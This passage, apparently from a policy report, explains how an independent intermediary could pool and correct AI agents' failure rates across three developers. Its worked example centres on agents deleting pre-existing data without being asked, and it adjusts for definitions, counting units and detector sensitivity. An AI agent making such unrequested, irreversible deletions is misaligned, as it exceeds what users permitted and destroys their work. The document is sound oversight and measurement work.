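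OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a small pilot, they ran an evaluation inside protected hardware, so the tester didn't have to reveal the questions and the developer didn't have to reveal the model. The pilot used a small public model as a stand-in and did not involve customers' logs.

Government institutes would be plausible intermediaries, since they already handle companies' secrets. Ezell and colleagues cite the British and American institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model as an example of how investigators could get access. However, no government institute is publicly known to have sampled customers' agent sessions. The history of ASRS suggests keeping the intermediary separate from any agency that can fine the companies.

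The Frontier Model Forum is the big AI companies' own organization, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. It could help them agree on definitions, but someone else should check the failure rates because the members fund the Forum.

### One failure rate from three developers

Suppose an intermediary wants to know in what share of sessions an agent deleted, without being asked, something that existed before the session began. Three developers send their figures for last month:

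| Developer | Reported figures | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 deletions in 250 million tool calls | 2.4 per 100,000 tool calls |
| B | 3,000 affected sessions out of 10 million | 30 per 100,000 sessions |
| C | 500 affected sessions out of 5 million | 10 per 100,000 sessions |

The three developers' figures aren't comparable, even though staff at each one have read the flagged cases and removed the false alarms. The apparent ranking, with Developer A's agent the safest and B's the most dangerous, may therefore be wrong.

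A counts deletions rather than sessions. Its sessions average 25 tool calls, so it had about 10 million sessions. If each affected session contained three deletions on average, the deletions A counted came from 2,000 sessions. A's detector finds 80% of affected sessions, so the estimated total is 2,500.

B uses a broader definition that includes temporary files the agent created itself. Excluding these, which make up 40% of its cases, leaves 1,800. B's detector finds 90% of cases, so the estimated total is 2,000.

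C uses the right definition and unit, but its detector finds only 25% of affected sessions. Its 500 cases therefore also become 2,000.

| Developer | Estimated affected sessions | All sessions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 10 million | 25 |
| B | 2,000 | 10 million | 20 |
| C | 2,000 | 5 million | 40 |
| All three | 6,500 | 25 million | 26 |

B now has the lowest rate and C the highest. Secure aggregation could hide each developer's count even from the intermediary, but then the intermediary couldn't make these corrections itself.

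The corrected rates are only as accurate as the sensitivity estimates used to calculate them. If C measured its detector's sensitivity by planting 40 failures and finding 10, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. C's failure rate could then be between 25 and 70 per 100,000, and the pooled rate between 23 and 32. The intermediary could narrow this range by planting several hundred failures in each developer's logs, or by running the same detector at all three developers.

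The estimate for A is even less certain if A can't link its tool calls into sessions. Its rate would be 75 per 100,000 if each affected session had one deletion, but 7.5 per 100,000 if each had ten. A would have to start recording which calls belong to the same session to settle this.

Definitions are easier to narrow than to widen after data collection. B can remove temporary files from its count because it recorded them, but C can't add cases that its detector wasn't designed to find. Developers should therefore record a broad category and label the cases within it, even if they publish only the narrower count.

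The intermediary might also count some sessions twice. A coding tool can use models from both A and B for one piece of work, and each developer would count the session as its own. Removing the duplicates requires an identifier that both developers can see, but it would make it easier to trace a user across companies.

Finally, C's customers may give their agents riskier work. The intermediary could compare the three developers' failure rates separately for each type of task, such as fixing tests or managing databases. If C still had twice B's failure rate on the same kind of work with similar permissions, C's agent would be a more likely cause.
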